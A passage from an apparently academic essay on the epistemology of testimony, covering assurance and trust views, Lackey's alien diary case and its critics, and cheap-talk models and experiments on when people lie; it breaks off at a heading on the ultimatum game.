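The further reason may be ordinary evidence about the speaker. Faulkner uses the term "predictive trust" for relying on someone because you predict that he will do as you hope. A customer trusts a bank teller in this way if he relies on her to transfer his money because tellers generally do their jobs.

Affective trust is relying on someone while expecting that your dependence on him will move him to be reliable. You think he ought to respond this way, and will resent it if he lets you down. A traveller who trusts the passer-by affectively presumes that he will see her need to find the station as a reason to tell her the truth. This presumption makes what he says likely to be true from her point of view, and Faulkner thinks it therefore makes believing him reasonable. Faulkner (2021), in *The Presumption of Assurance*, compares this with how a trusting person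 presumes that a promise is genuine.

The presumption need not be a belief. Faulkner describes a shopkeeper who knowingly employs a convicted thief. Her evidence about whether he wants to reform is evenly split at best, but she trusts him with the till and takes his word at the end of the day that it balances. Faulkner accepts, however, that strong evidence against someone can make it impossible to trust him.

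Hinchman objects that the hearer can then give herself a reason to believe something merely by deciding to trust. Faulkner accepts this, but says it is possible only in a society that already has norms of trusting people and telling them the truth. He also distinguishes justification from knowledge. A mathematician's word can justify you in believing a theorem, but you know the theorem only because somebody has proved it.

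The shopkeeper also has a practical purpose that the traveller lacks. She may want to give the man a second chance, and trusting him helps to do that even if money goes missing from the till. The traveller just wants to find the station, so trusting someone helps her only if their answer is true.

Philip Pettit, in "The Cunning of Trust" (1995), described how trust might make such answers more likely. In Graham's account of the argument, Lindy wants Andy to think well of her. Andy shows her that he is relying on her and thinks she would not abuse this. She can keep his good opinion only by proving reliable, which gives her a motive to do so. If Andy knows all this, he has a reason to rely on her. Pettit calls people who respond in this way trust-responsive, and distinguishes them from people who would have been reliable anyway out of loyalty, virtue or prudence.

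The traveller could try this by saying, "I'm completely lost, and you look as if you know the town." A lazy man might well take more care over his answer. But a liar can earn her good opinion with any answer she believes. She may thank the taxi driver's brother warmly for warning her about the four miles, and he will be gone by the time she finds out and thinks less of him.

### Graham's criticism

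Graham, who thinks that the speaker's motive makes testimony reliable, argues that Faulkner's own theory makes the hearer's trust unnecessary. Faulkner says testimony is reliable because speakers have internalised a norm of telling the truth. But belief looked unreasonable in the testimony game only because speakers seemed to care about nothing except influence. If they already want to inform people, the hearer doesn't need a special reason to believe them in every case, and she doesn't need to motivate them by trusting them.

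In his replies in the symposium, Faulkner denies that a hearer's trust has to motivate the speaker. A trustworthy speaker responds to the hearer's need for information, and someone who tells the truth only to avoid her resentment is not trustworthy. Faulkner's 2014 paper illustrates the difference with a thirsty man who asks a householder for water from the well. The householder refuses and goes indoors, which the man resents. But the well is poisoned, and the householder has gone to fetch clean water. He has done what a trustworthy person would do, though not what the man expected.

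Faulkner also argues that a norm of truth-telling holds only in some places, whereas speakers' interests differ from hearers' everywhere. He thinks that if the traveller's right to believe people depends on a local norm, that right really has a reductionist justification, with the premise that speakers of this type tend to be reliable. In reply to the objection about young children, Faulkner doubts that at any age they clearly gain knowledge from testimony while clearly lacking any reason to believe it.

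Graham has the stronger argument here. On his account, the traveller does not need the premise about local speakers, because her right to believe them depends on whether they are honest, not on whether she can say so. Faulkner also concedes much of what Graham wanted when he appeals to need, because if a good speaker responds to the traveller's need, her trust usually makes no difference to whether his answer is true. Her trust may still help to show that she believes him responsibly, but presuming that a stranger will care about her need seems only as sensible as her grounds for presuming it.

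### Strangers and absent writers

Neither Hinchman nor Faulkner requires the speaker and hearer to have met before. A stranger can invite the traveller to trust him as fully as a friend can, and her need is obvious to anyone she asks. But the responsibility he takes on is hard to enforce. Hinchman says that a hearer whose belief is challenged is entitled to turn to the speaker for his reasons. When the traveller's companion asks her five minutes later how she knows the way, the stranger has gone. She could have asked for his reasons at the time, but Hinchman thinks that challenging a speaker is incompatible with taking his word. On Graham's reconstruction of Moran, her position is even worse, because the value of an assurance depends on her right to complain, and she will probably never use it.

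A writer may not know that a particular reader exists. A guidebook writer has never heard of the traveller, but he addresses anyone who reads the book. Hinchman allows that a writer can tell things to the readers of a journal, so he can probably treat the guidebook as an invitation to the traveller. He compares doubtful cases to a party invitation that someone posts in the street for the neighbours but that people from other streets also read.

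Suppose instead that the traveller finds a scrap of paper in her hotel room, on which an earlier guest has written for his own use, "Station: second left, past church." Goldberg (2010), in *Assertion, Testimony, and the Epistemic Significance of Speech*, suggests that private writing such as a diary may count as testimony even though the writer does not wish to communicate with anybody. But the guest has not invited the traveller to trust him. Hinchman would treat her like someone who overhears a remark, and he accepts Fricker's view that overhearers need independent reasons. Moran's account, at least as Graham reconstructs it, also gives her no reason to believe the note, because the guest has given nobody else a right to complain. She cannot trust the guest affectively, since he could not respond to a need he did not know about.

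Faulkner acknowledges in the symposium that assurance theory seems limited to face-to-face telling. But he argues that face-to-face trust comes first, because its norms make what people say regular enough for others to gather ordinary evidence about it. The traveller can use such evidence to trust the note predictively. The guest presumably wanted to catch his own train and had no reason to deceive himself. If she found a similar note in the handwriting of the taxi driver's brother, placing the station round the corner, she would do better to believe it than the assurance the brother gave her in the street.

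## The alien's diary: a speaker from outside the community

The traveller can learn something from the hotel guest's note because she knows a good deal about hotel guests, including that they catch trains and write things down to remember them. The American philosopher Jennifer Lackey invented a case in which the reader knows nothing like this about the writer. Malagutti considers this case the greatest challenge facing anti-reductionists.

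Lackey published the case in 2006 and used it again in her book *Learning from Words* (2008). Sam, an ordinary human, is walking through a forest when he sees someone in the distance drop a book. He can tell from her appearance that she is an alien, but he knows nothing about her kind or her planet. He loses sight of her and picks up the book, which looks like a diary and seems to be in English. The first page says that tigers have eaten some of the aliens who were exploring the Earth, and Sam believes it.

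Lackey stipulates that Sam is right: the book is a diary, the alien writes English, and the entry is true and reliable. Christopoulos (2019), in *A Theory of Epistemic Trust and Testimony*, sets out the conditions that Lackey wants the case to meet. They include everything Lackey thinks an anti-reductionist could ask for, such as that Sam's faculties are in order and his surroundings are suitable for receiving reliable reports, so that he lacks only reasons to trust the author. Lackey defends the requirement about surroundings with the example of Marvin, who stops in a strange town and asks where he is. Alfred truthfully answers "Smithville", but he is the only person there who reliably shares information with outsiders. Lackey denies that Marvin knows where he is, because he was lucky to ask Alfred.

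### Deception, Twenglish and fiction

Lackey thinks it would be irrational for Sam to believe the diary, because he cannot settle three doubts about it.

The aliens may think it acceptable to deceive others. This possibility mainly weakens the arguments from norms. Graham, like Simion and Kelp, explains a stranger's honesty by a social norm, and Sam does not know whether the alien's community has one. Coady would reply that aliens who lied about everything could not keep a language going. Malagutti imagines that they might follow a rule of asserting only what is false. But if they all always followed it, their children would learn to take every sentence to mean its opposite. On Lewis's account, the aliens would then be truthful speakers of a language other than English. Sam has more reason to worry about selective lying, such as a custom of misleading outsiders, which the aliens could practise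 without damaging their language.

The diary may also be in a language that merely looks like English. Lackey calls it Twenglish and supposes that its speakers use the sign for "not" to affirm things. As Malagutti reads her, a sentence without "not" would then be a denial, so "Tigers have eaten some of us" would mean that they haven't. This doubt undermines the arguments from a shared language, because Sam does not know that he and the alien share one. Under Burge's Understanding Principle, a hearer may move from seeming to understand a statement to believing that the speaker made it, but Sam has reason to question that step. Coady's explorers on Mars could check their translations by noticing what the Martians said in front of trees and lakes. Sam can't do this because he has only the diary.

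Finally, the apparent diary may be what we would call science fiction. A novelist who writes that tigers ate the explorers neither lies nor breaks a norm of assertion, because she asserts nothing. Even if Sam knew that the aliens always obeyed the knowledge norm, he would not know whether it applied to this book. Burge's Acceptance Principle has the same limit, since it covers only what somebody presents as true. Knowing the language would not help him either, because novels use the same words as diaries.

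Perrine notes in *In Defense of Non-Reductionism in the Epistemology of Testimony* that even human diaries contain much besides factual reports, and he suggests replacing the diary with a captain's log. Lackey also has a spoken version, in which George catches up with an alien who tells him, in what sounds like English, that she had oranges for breakfast. This version makes fiction less likely and is a fairer test for assurance theorists, who would already say that the reader of a private diary needs independent evidence. The alien speaks to George directly, but he knows as little as Sam does about whether she can be trusted.

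### Lackey's two-sided view

In *On Testimony*, Lackey explained to Marshall that, for all Sam knows, each of these possibilities is just as likely as the alien being a reliable speaker of English. Since Sam cannot tell which is true, he should withhold belief. Taken literally, equal likelihood means the diary has about a one in four chance of being honest.

Those even odds are hard to defend. An alien who fills a page with grammatical English has very probably learned it from humans, and she would soon have noticed if she had the meaning of "not" reversed. But this argument supplies the kind of reason that Lackey thinks Sam needs.

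She concludes that a hearer must have some positive reasons to accept what a speaker says. This need not be hard to satisfy, because she thinks ordinary experience supplies three kinds of evidence. The first concerns the setting. An astronomy lecture, for example, deserves more trust than an astrology lecture. The second concerns the subject, as people are more reliable about what they had for dinner than about their children's achievements. The third concerns the type of speaker. Accountants tend to be reliable about taxes, while politicians in mid-campaign tend to be unreliable about their opponents. The traveller has all three kinds of evidence about a passer-by who gives her directions, but Sam has none about the alien.

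Lackey does not think good reasons are enough, however. In another of her examples, a man has excellent grounds for trusting a friend, who tells him that a woman is an authority on wild birds. The woman then tells him that albatrosses have the largest wingspan of any wild bird. She is right, but the friend was mistaken about her. She is incompetent and insincere, and she believes this only because she wants it to be true. Lackey says the man's belief is not justified, although he reasoned perfectly well.

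She therefore divides the work between the two parties, in a view that she calls dualism. The speaker has to be reliable and the hearer has to be rational. On her full account, which Malagutti quotes, a hearer knows something on the basis of a speaker's testimony only if

1. she believes it on the basis of the content of his testimony;
2. his testimony is reliable or otherwise conducive to truth;
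3. she is a reliable or properly functioning recipient of testimony;
4. the environment is suitable for receiving reliable testimony;
5. she has no undefeated defeaters;
6. she has appropriate positive reasons for accepting what he says.

Sam is supposed to meet the first five conditions and fail the sixth.

In *Review, Lackey, "Learning from Words"*, Faulkner (2009) agrees that hearers need reasons but denies that dualism is a middle position. A reductionist can also say that reasons justify a belief only when they connect the hearer to a speaker who is actually reliable. On this view, the man in the bird example has reasonable grounds that happen to be bad. Faulkner concludes that Lackey is a sophisticated reductionist. He seems to be right that the bird example refutes only reductionists who think justification depends entirely on the hearer's own reasons.

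Christopoulos objects that Lackey has overreacted to the alien. He thinks a hearer needs positive reasons only when her surroundings are unfriendly, and he measures friendliness by a ratio:

friendliness = perceived safety of the surroundings ÷ what the hearer has at stake

This explains why people want more evidence for a medical diagnosis than for the time of the next bus. It works less well for Sam, because low stakes reduce the harm of a mistake without making the diary more likely to be true. If he is only curious about tigers and has almost nothing at stake, the ratio could be high even though he can't tell a diary from a novel.

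### Perrine's reply

Perrine agrees with Lackey that Sam does not know what happened to the explorers. He denies that this refutes anti-reductionism, because he thinks Sam has a defeater.

Perrine's argument starts from what an average adult has learned about testimony. Sam knows that people lie, make mistakes, joke and misunderstand each other. He also knows from experience that people hardly ever speak a language that only looks like English, so he can ignore that possibility when a neighbour talks to him. He knows that he has no such experience of aliens. Perrine concludes that Sam ought to doubt whether the diary is reliable, and so has a defeater even if he never actually doubts it.

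Lackey might object that nothing in Sam's evidence shows that the alien is unreliable. Perrine accepts this, but replies that a person can have good reason to doubt a source without good reason to think it unreliable. This is surely correct, since someone who finds an unlabelled bottle of pills has no evidence that they are poisonous but should still wonder whether they are.

The more serious objection is that Perrine has in effect conceded Lackey's point. If Sam should doubt the diary simply because he has no evidence in its favour, then hearers do need positive evidence. Perrine answers that two facts together produce the defeater. The first is that Sam believes an alien dropped the book and has no evidence about alien testimony. The second is that he knows many ways testimony goes wrong. Perrine removes each fact in turn to show that neither is enough alone.

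In Perrine's first variant, Sam finds the book without seeing who dropped it. It describes tigers eating some explorers in part of Asia, and nothing in it shows that its author was an alien. Perrine thinks Sam can know from the book that this happened. In the other variant, Sam is four years old. He sees the alien, recognises it as one from his television programmes, reads the diary and believes it. Perrine thinks this Sam also knows, because a child who has not learned the ways testimony can go wrong does not have to rule them out.

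Sam's belief in the first variant certainly seems reasonable, but it is less clear whether it is knowledge. On Perrine's own account, Sam may dismiss the strange possibilities because he can reasonably assume that the diary's author is human. That assumption is false, and philosophers are usually reluctant to count a belief as knowledge if it rests on a false assumption.

The case of the child will persuade only readers who already think that small children gain knowledge by believing whatever they hear. It also implies that Sam could lose the ability to learn from the diary by growing up. Perrine accepts this and says that adults face higher standards because they know more about testimony. The implication is less strange than it sounds, since learning that a thermometer is sometimes faulty can also take away a person's right to rely on it without checking.

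### Kusch's doubts about the case

Perrine reports a different criticism from the philosopher Martin Kusch, who doubts that Sam is entitled to regard the alien as a person capable of giving testimony. If he isn't, his hesitation is no evidence for or against anti-reductionism, which concerns what to do when somebody has testified. Perrine thinks Lackey could repair the case by changing its details. George's alien, who turns and speaks to him about breakfast, already looks much more like someone giving testimony. People can also ask whether they are entitled to regard AI systems, another new kind of source, as persons capable of giving testimony.

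Kusch makes a broader complaint in ALWS (2011), a collection of abstracts from the Austrian Ludwig Wittgenstein Society. He denies that people have clear intuitions about the alien, because the case is so far from ordinary testimony that nobody knows how to extend their usual judgements to it. Gelfert raised a similar worry about much more ordinary examples. Readers probably differ in how they picture the alien, and someone who imagines a uniformed crew member will trust the diary more readily than someone who imagines a creature unlike any human.

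Yet Lackey, Faulkner and Perrine, who disagree about most of the theory, all think that Sam should not simply believe the diary. Kusch may also disagree with Lackey less than he seems to. According to Perrine, Kusch agrees with Burge that Sam has a prima facie entitlement to believe the diary, which further considerations can defeat. Perrine accepts this too, but thinks Sam's entitlement is defeated.

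### Malagutti's charge of one-sidedness

In *Perrine’s Asymmetry*, Malagutti objects that Perrine uses Sam's background knowledge one-sidedly. Sam has learned from human beings both that testimony can go wrong and that it seldom goes wrong in bizarre ways. Perrine applies the first lesson to everyone, including aliens, but the second only to humans, and Malagutti sees no justification for this. If both lessons concern only humans, Sam has no more reason to doubt the alien than the four-year-old has. If both concern all speakers, Sam may dismiss the bizarre possibilities for aliens too. Either way, he lacks the defeater that Perrine wants.

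Perrine answered him in a private conversation, which Malagutti describes in his thesis. The bad news about what can happen carries over to new kinds of speaker, but the good news about how often it happens does not. Similarly, knowing a lot about which foods are nutritious for humans doesn't tell us what is nutritious for aliens.

This answer seems right. One example is enough to show that something can happen, but estimating how often it happens takes many examples of the right kind. Someone who has been bitten by a dog knows that an unfamiliar animal might bite, but she can learn little about how often that animal bites from years of living with gentle dogs.

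Malagutti makes two further objections. He first asks why Perrine draws the line at human beings rather than at a nationality or at rational agents in general. There may be no exact answer, but everyone who learns from experience has to decide how far to generalize from it, and the traveller does so whenever she arrives in a new town.

His other objection is harder to answer. If the possibility of error threatens all testimony, every adult has a doubt to overcome. Perrine lets adults overcome it by drawing on their experience of people, so they seem to need positive reasons after all. Perrine can reply that experience only removes the doubt and that the speaker's word still supplies the justification, which preserves anti-reductionism as a theory of where justification comes from. But an adult with no experience of speakers like the alien would still not be justified, which is most of what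 Lackey wanted to show.

Malagutti makes the same complaint about Simion, who holds that the alien is outside the social contract that gives humans a reason to be honest. He asks how Sam is supposed to know this. If being an alien is a defeater in itself, Simion has not explained why, and if the trouble is that nobody has shown aliens to be members, she is asking for positive evidence. She does suggest part of an explanation in a remark Malagutti quotes, where she says that joining the contract is rational only for vulnerable creatures like us. Sam does not know whether aliens need one another's help or fear one another's disapproval, so he cannot assume that the usual penalties for lying would deter them.

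### Malagutti's case for Burge

Malagutti concludes that anti-reductionists should stop basing the right to believe on facts about human society. Anyone who does so, he argues, ends up reasoning that this testimony is human, that experience has shown human testimony to be credible, and that this testimony is therefore credible. Faulkner describes reductionism as this kind of reasoning. Burge argues from an intelligible message to a rational source, and from a rational source to truth, without mentioning human beings. Malagutti thinks Burge's is the only available account that can deal with the alien without becoming reductionist.

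It avoids the charge of relying on human experience, but it leaves Lackey's doubts largely unresolved. If the diary is in Twenglish, Sam only seems to understand it. If it is a novel, nobody has presented it as true. And a rational alien might have reasons to lie, as the taxi driver's brother does.

Sam also has a reason to hesitate under Burge's own theory. As Graham explains it, a hearer outside normal conditions stays entitled to believe what he is told only while he has no reason to suspect that conditions are abnormal. Sam has a strong reason to suspect this, because humans learned to talk from other humans and he has just watched an alien drop the book. In the version where he never sees the alien, he has no such reason and stays entitled. On this reading, Burge's theory leads to much the same conclusions as Perrine's.

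### Whether the diagnosis matters to Sam

Whether Sam's belief is faulty because he has a defeater or because he has no positive reasons, he should suspend judgement about the tigers and try to find out more about the author. The traveller's belief is acceptable on either view, because her experience of people and their directions gives her the reasons that Lackey requires and resolves the doubts that Perrine thinks an adult should have.

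The two sides disagree only about a hearer who has no reasons to trust a speaker and also doesn't know how speakers go wrong. The four-year-old is one example. Kusch describes another from Lackey, in which a woman who has lost all her commonsense beliefs about human psychology finds a human being's diary. Lackey says the woman needs positive reasons to believe it. If she has also forgotten that people lie and make things up, Perrine's reasoning suggests that she has no defeater and may believe what she reads. But neither she nor the child could follow the advice to look for reasons, because neither can see why anyone's word might need checking. The disagreement is therefore about how other people should describe the woman's and the child's beliefs. Kusch may be right that we say small children "know" things in a different sense from adults, which would make even that disagreement smaller.

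Perrine's diagnosis is more useful to Sam, though, because a defeater consists of particular doubts that he can investigate. The advice to find some positive reasons doesn't specify which reasons or how many.

### What would change the verdict

Perrine says that if Sam reasonably believed he was the aliens' ambassador to Earth and was waiting for instructions in a diary, it would no longer be clearly irrational for him to believe the book. He would know that its author meant to inform him and expected him to understand.

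Without such an appointment, Sam could start with the sentences he can check. Suppose the diary says the river in this forest runs north and it rained on Tuesday, and Sam knows both are true. In Twenglish those sentences would be false denials, so he can rule out Twenglish. But a liar or a novelist would probably get the river and the rain right too. On Lackey's even odds, the chance that the diary is honest rises only from one in four to one in three.

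Evidence about the genre would help him more. He might find other books by the same crew that record the same deaths on the same date, or pages of fuel readings that no novelist would bother to invent. If he became confident that this was a private diary in our sense, he would also have less reason to fear deception, since people seldom lie in notes meant only for themselves. He might still wonder whether the diarist, as a newcomer to Earth, could tell a tiger from a leopard.

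He might instead find the explorers' remains, marked by a tiger's teeth. That would justify his belief about what happened, but he would no longer be taking the alien's word for it.

The evidence about the genre also depends on the book not having been planted on the path. If the aliens wanted to keep humans out of the forest, they might write a convincing private diary about man-eating tigers, complete with fuel readings, and leave it where a walker was sure to see it.

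## Whether honesty survives when lying pays

Aliens who planted a false diary to keep walkers out of a forest would be lying for gain, as the taxi driver's brother does. So far, such a motive has counted as a defeater only if the hearer knew about it. But motives vary in strength, and many speakers who would gain by lying also share some of the hearer's aims. A mechanic may want to sell a customer slightly more work than her car needs, but he doesn't want her brakes to fail. Economists have worked out how much a hearer can learn from such a speaker.

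### How much a biased speaker can credibly say

Cheap talk consists of messages that cost nothing to send and bind the sender to nothing. The standard model of it comes from Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. A speaker knows something that the hearer does not. He sends her a message, and she then takes an action that affects them both. In the leading example of Sobel's *Cheap Talk* (2007), the speaker knows a number t, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Let t be the amount of work the car needs, from none to a complete overhaul, and let a be the amount the customer orders. Their losses are

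customer's loss = (a − t)²

mechanic's loss = (a − t − b)²

The customer does best to order exactly what the car needs, but the mechanic would like her to order b more, where b is his bias. Suppose b is 0.1. Both of their losses depend on what she orders and not on what he says, so what he says is cheap talk.

If the customer ordered whatever the mechanic recommended, he would say 0.5 when he found that the car needed 0.4. She would expect this and subtract 0.1, so he would say 0.6, and she would have to subtract more. Exact figures therefore cannot be credible.

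A mechanic who wants a customer to order more work than her car needs can still be believed if his statement is vague enough. Suppose the car needs an amount of work t, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and he wants her to order 0.1 more than that. He says "minor work" when t is below 0.3 and "major work" when it is above. Her best response is to order the average for the range, which is 0.15 after "minor" and 0.65 after "major". He then never gains by using the wrong word. If t is exactly 0.3, he wants her to order 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both orders, so he does not mind which word he uses. If t is 0.2, he wants her to order 0.3, which is closer to 0.15, so he says "minor". If t is 0.35, he wants her to order 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so he says "major".

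The same reasoning gives the dividing point for any bias. Call it x. The customer orders x/2 after "minor" and (1 + x)/2 after "major". At the dividing point the mechanic wants x + b, which must lie halfway between the two orders:

x + b = 1/4 + x/2, so x = 1/2 − 2b

With a bias of 0.1, the cutoff x is 0.3. With a bias of 0.25, x is 0, so "minor" no longer covers any cases. Suppose the bias is 0.3 and the customer would order almost nothing after "minor" and about 0.5 after "major". Even if the car is in perfect order, the mechanic wants her to order 0.3, which is closer to 0.5 than to 0. He therefore always says "major", so she learns nothing from the word and orders 0.5 whatever he says.

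A smaller bias allows more than two messages. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, shows that each range must be longer than the one below it by 4b. When b is 0.1, there is no room for a third range, because the upper two would have to be longer than 0.4 and 0.8. The table gives the largest number of messages this rule allows for several biases. The last column gives the customer's average loss as a share of what it would be if the mechanic said nothing.

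| Mechanic's bias | Most messages he can credibly use | Customer's remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 37% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 19% |
| 0.01 | 7 | 4% |

The ranges are also uneven. With a bias of 0.1, "minor" places the car within a range 0.3 wide and "major" within a range 0.7 wide, so the customer learns more from "minor", the statement that earns the mechanic less.

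Honesty is easier when the possible answers come in steps. Suppose a mechanic is asked how many of four brake pads need replacing. Each pad counts for 0.25, and he has a bias of 0.1, meaning he wants the customer to order 0.1 more than she needs. To exaggerate, he would have to add a whole pad. She would then order 0.15 more than he wants, whereas the truth leaves her only 0.1 short, so he tells the truth. Wolitzky points out that this works because the speaker cannot shade his answer "just a bit". Similarly, a slightly biased passer-by may gain nothing by lying about whether the station is on the left or the right.

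However small the bias is, the model also has a worse solution, which game theorists call babbling. The customer ignores the mechanic, so he has no reason to choose his words carefully, and because he doesn't, she is right to ignore him. Sobel and Crawford favoured the most informative solution, which both parties prefer in this example, but the model doesn't guarantee that a mechanic and a new customer will reach it.

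When the two parties' interests are completely opposed, the only outcome is babbling, in which the speaker's words carry no information. Sobel adds that talk can inform the hearer only if speakers who know different facts want her to do different things. The taxi driver's brother doesn't meet this condition, because he wants the traveller to take the taxi whether the station is four miles away or round the corner. If she knew this, she should ignore his answer.

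### What the hearer may believe

*Caveat Auditor* (2024) argues that a hearer should adjust her trust to a speaker's incentives, much as a buyer should be wary of a seller's claims. The cheap-talk model gives an idea of how large the adjustment should be. If a mechanic with a bias of 0.1 says that the car needs 0.8 of an overhaul, the customer is not justified in believing that figure, but she may believe that the car needs more than 0.3, provided they both use words as the informative solution requires. Her belief will be less exact than the mechanic's, though the difference shrinks as his bias does.

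A conflict of interest seems to differ from the defeaters that philosophers usually discuss. When a passer-by winks at a friend, the traveller loses the right to believe what the passer-by said. If a mechanic has a moderate conflict of interest, the customer loses the right to believe the mechanic's exact words but may still believe something weaker. An anti-reductionist could accept this by saying that a defeater can apply to part of a statement. A reductionist would point out that the customer has to know roughly how biased mechanics are before she can tell which part she may still believe.

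She also has to know how mechanics talk. A customer and a mechanic will probably come to use "minor" and "major" the same way only after they, or others in the town, have been through many repairs. A newcomer could therefore know exactly how biased the mechanic is and still misunderstand him.

A conflict of interest can distort what a speaker says even when he is sincere. Müller (2022), in *Epistemic Dependence, Cognitive Irrationality, and Epistemic Conflicts of Interests*, draws on research showing that people tend to form and share beliefs that are false but useful to them. A mechanic who profits from replacing brake pads may come to believe that they wear out faster than they do. Guilt about lying would not correct him, because he believes what he says. Müller takes such problems as a reason for social norms about how people form and share beliefs.

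### Repeated dealings, reputation and penalties

The limit of 0.25 applies to a single message. In *Straight Talk*, Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017) found that a long exchange of messages can improve the best outcome for biases between 0.125 and about 0.35. Some speakers who could not credibly convey anything in a single message can therefore do so in a conversation.

Repeated dealings change the speaker's incentives. Suppose a mechanic gains £10 by lying to a customer, who will certainly find out and never return. If he is honest, he earns £3 each time she comes back, and after each visit there is a probability p that she will need him again. Her future custom is worth 3p/(1 − p) pounds to him, so honesty pays only if p is at least 10/13, or about 77 per cent. He may well have this incentive to be honest with a regular customer, but not with a traveller who is leaving town.

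A speaker's concern for his reputation can also make him less honest. Suppose customers suspect that some mechanics invent work. A mechanic who finds that a car needs an overhaul may say it needs only minor work, leaving the customer with bad brakes, because the truth would make him look like a cheat.

A norm against lying can enter the model as a cost. Sobel's notes describe a version by the economist Navin Kartik in which the speaker loses more the further his message is from the truth. Suppose the mechanic can name any figure m, and that lying adds k(m − t)² to his loss, where k measures how much he minds. He might mind because he feels guilty or because he expects punishment. One solution is for him always to exaggerate by the same amount, c, which the customer subtracts. If he raised his figure slightly above this, he would move her order closer to what he wants but pay more for the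 lie. These effects balance when kc = b, so

c = b/k

With a bias of 0.1 and a k of 0.5, he adds 0.2 to every figure. A customer who knows this subtracts 0.2 and learns exactly how much work the car needs. The penalty has not made the mechanic truthful, but it has made his exaggeration predictable. (If he could not name a figure above 1, mechanics with badly worn cars would all give much the same answer.)

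This solution is good for local customers but bad for strangers. A visitor who takes the mechanic at his word orders 0.2 too much, even though he talks to her as he does to everyone else. A community can therefore communicate reliably without a norm that protects people who take what they hear literally.

### What people do when a lie would pay

In laboratory experiments, speakers are more honest than the cheap-talk model predicts. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017) surveys these experiments, several of which confirm that speakers convey more when their interests are closer to the hearers'. But Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang tested a conflict of interest so large that, in theory, messages should have conveyed nothing. Speakers still told the truth more often than was in their interest, and hearers believed them too readily. Their average earnings were close to the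 theoretical prediction, so the extra honesty did not leave them better off.

Hearers can lose money by believing what they are told. In an experiment by Robert Forsythe and colleagues, sellers who knew an asset's quality could describe it to buyers as low, medium or high. Buyers often believed sellers who overstated the quality, and paid more than the asset was worth. In theory, buyers should have ignored the descriptions and no trade should have taken place.

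Blume and colleagues credit the economist Uri Gneezy with starting the experimental literature on lying and deception. In his 2005 study, a sender saw two ways of dividing money between himself and a receiver, who never saw the amounts. Option A was always better for her and option B for him. He could tell her that either A or B would earn her more, and she then chose one. Gneezy varied the amounts to see whether people consider only their own gain.

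| Sender's gain from option B | Receiver's loss from option B | Senders who lied |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% |

About 78 per cent of receivers chose the option that the message recommended. Senders lied more often when they stood to gain more, and less often when the receiver stood to lose more. People in a comparison group chose an option for the other person without sending a message, and 66, 42 and 90 per cent of them chose the selfish one in the three conditions. Many people who would take a stranger's money were therefore unwilling to lie to get it, which suggests that something other than concern for the stranger restrained them.

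In another common design, a person rolls a die in private and reports the number, and the experimenter pays more for some numbers than for others. The experimenter can't catch an individual liar but can compare the group's reports with the results expected from fair dice. Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined 90 similar studies, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying, and larger payments made little difference. They concluded that people want both to be honest and to look honest. Someone who reports the highest-paying number may worry about seeming to lie, even though nobody can check the roll.

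These results do not show that people resist every laboratory lie equally. Sobel's *What are the Costs of Lies?* describes experiments in which most subjects lied as much as they could. A report of a die roll also differs from ordinary testimony because no hearer relies on it to decide what to do, and only the experimenter loses money if it is false.

### Excuses for lying

Bicchieri, Dimant and Sonderegger (2019), in *It's Not A Lie If You Believe It*, asked how people who lie about a die roll justify it to themselves. Participants earned money for reporting a five and nothing for reporting any other number. Before the roll, some guessed whether most people in an earlier session had been honest, and others guessed whether most of those people approved of honesty. The researchers paid for accurate guesses. They told half of the participants about the die task before they guessed and the other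 half only afterwards.

Participants who knew they would soon have a chance to lie were more likely to guess that most people had lied, and they reported more fives. Those who guessed before learning about the task gave a less cynical answer and then lied less. They seem to have found it hard to abandon their first belief, even though a more cynical one would have given them an excuse to lie.

Participants' guesses about approval, by contrast, were much the same whether or not they knew about the task. They lied at the same high rate in both cases, even though they believed that most people disapproved of lying. In a follow-up experiment, new participants inferred from other people's honest behaviour that those people disapproved of lying, but they did not infer honest behaviour from disapproval.

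This is a problem for accounts in which disapproval keeps speakers honest. Bicchieri and colleagues explain the results by supposing that many people follow a norm only if they think that others both follow it and expect them to. If so, a passer-by who believes that everyone in town overcharges visitors will find it easy to lie to a visitor, even if he knows that his neighbours would disapprove. Such a norm could also collapse quickly if people heard a few stories about successful cheats. However, no participant in the experiment had to face someone who disapproved, so the results do not show that open criticism would have failed too.

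### Whether people expect the truth to work better

People may also tell the truth because they think others will believe it more readily than a lie. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025), in *Why Don't People Lie More?*, asked 1,011 Americans to judge three conversations. In one, a car seller tells a buyer that he has never carried his dog in the car. Participants thought the buyer would believe him 46 per cent of the time if this was true and 27 per cent if it was a lie. They expected similar gaps between sincere and insincere praise of a friend's cooking or writing.

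In a second experiment, 100 students each recorded two short videos, one describing a real news story from the *New York Times* and the other describing a story they had made up. They earned $10 if a viewer thought the story was real. The students overestimated how convincing they were when they told the truth. They expected viewers to believe 67 per cent of the true videos and 51 per cent of the false ones, but the 193 viewers, who each watched 20 videos, believed 56 per cent of the true ones and 52 per cent of the false ones.

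In the third experiment, 276 students chose which kind of video to record. The researchers varied the payment for a false video and whether senders were paid only if they convinced a viewer.

| | True and false videos both pay $10 | True pays $10, false pays $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Sender must convince a viewer | 94% chose the truth | 67% chose the truth |
| Sender gets the money anyway | 90% chose the truth | 18% chose the truth |

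Most students lied when a lie paid $10 more for certain, but most told the truth when they had to convince somebody. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia conclude that many people stay honest because they overestimate how persuasive the truth is, and that a dislike of lying is not the main reason in this setting.

Part of the difference, though, comes from the size of the reward. On the students' own estimates, a true video would earn 67 per cent of $10, or $6.70 on average, and a false one 51 per cent of $20, or $10.20. They therefore stood to gain an extra $3.50 by lying when they had to convince a viewer, but $10 when they did not. Even if they had expected viewers to believe true and false videos equally often, say 52 per cent of the time, the extra would have been only $5.20. Some students may have disliked lying enough to turn down $3.50 but not $10. The researchers' calculations combine mistaken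 beliefs with a moderate dislike of lying and a dislike of risk.

The setting probably also weakened the norm against lying. The experimenters offered the false video as a legitimate choice, and viewers knew that half of the videos were false. Believing a false one would not make anyone lose a deposit or miss a train. The share who told the truth when lying was sure to earn them $10 more, 18 per cent, may therefore be a poor guide to how many passers-by would refuse £10 to misdirect a traveller.

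### The ultimatum game

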